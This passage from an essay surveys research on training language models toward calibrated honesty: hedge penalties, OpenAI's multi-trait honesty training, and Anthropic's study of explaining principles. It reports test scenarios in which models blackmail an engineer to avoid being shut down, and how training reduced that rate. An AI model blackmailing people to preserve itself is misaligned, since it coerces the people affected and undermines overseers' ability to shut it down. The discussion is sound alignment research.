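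Some developers already discourage models from hedging to please a judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows each caption a number of uncertain phrases that depends on its length. Each extra phrase cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five cut it by 39%. This would deter a model from adding "may" to every sentence. But the method counts hedges without checking whether they are warranted, so a careful account of five weak studies might be penalized for hedges it needs to be accurate.

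### Broad training in honesty

OpenAI has come closest to training on evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, using model-written conversations in twelve fields. Each conversation had its own marking criteria.

In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about treating Crohn's disease with curcumin, a compound in turmeric. The user can't find a trial the model cited earlier and asks for "only claims I can defend". The criteria require the model to withdraw the claim, avoid invented citations, and give a "calibrated evidence summary" that separates Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis, where the evidence is stronger. In the sample answer, the model calls curcumin "promising but unproven" for Crohn's.

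This is very close to asking for the defensible core. But the criteria mostly penalize overstatement, so a model that understated the evidence on ulcerative colitis might be penalized only slightly. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained on many traits at once, so their results don't show whether the model got better at judging how strong a claim should be.

These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, but the model's average score on new conversations of the same kind rose from 0.41 to 0.61. It also beat a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, covering subjects such as deception and health. The difference was statistically significant on 30 of the 53, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a separate run, the team left out every conversation about health or science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. This makes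 it more plausible that good habits could spread from one field to another, although none of these evaluations tested the reporting of research on its own.

### When trained behaviour carries over

Developers also write down how their models should behave, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. A written principle has little effect if training rewards contrary behavior. *The Polite Liar* makes this argument about Anthropic, noting that the company included truthfulness among its training principles but raters still tended to choose confident answers.

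A principle may work better if the model also learns the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

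Another weakness of training on scenarios that resembled the test was that it didn't improve behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Behaviour in the audit did improve with a much smaller dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution. Training on it also reduced bad behaviour on the test about as much as training on 28 times as much data made of near-copies of the test. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

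In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of written rules before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed.

This is only indirect evidence, because blackmail in an invented office has little in common with dropping a "may" from a medical summary. A model usually has plenty of information about why blackmail is wrong, whereas judging a trial takes statistical skill that an explanation of honesty won't supply. For example, Igoe and colleagues' classifier became better calibrated in an unfamiliar field without getting any better at distinguishing strong hypotheses from weak ones.

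Still, the results suggest an inexpensive experiment. A developer could train one model on corrected summaries of medical trials, and another on the same summaries plus a sentence explaining each choice of words. The developer would then have both models summarise economics papers, and would count overstatements and understatements separately. The explanations would have taught the second model something about evidence in general if it made fewer errors of both kinds, but only a style if it just hedged more.
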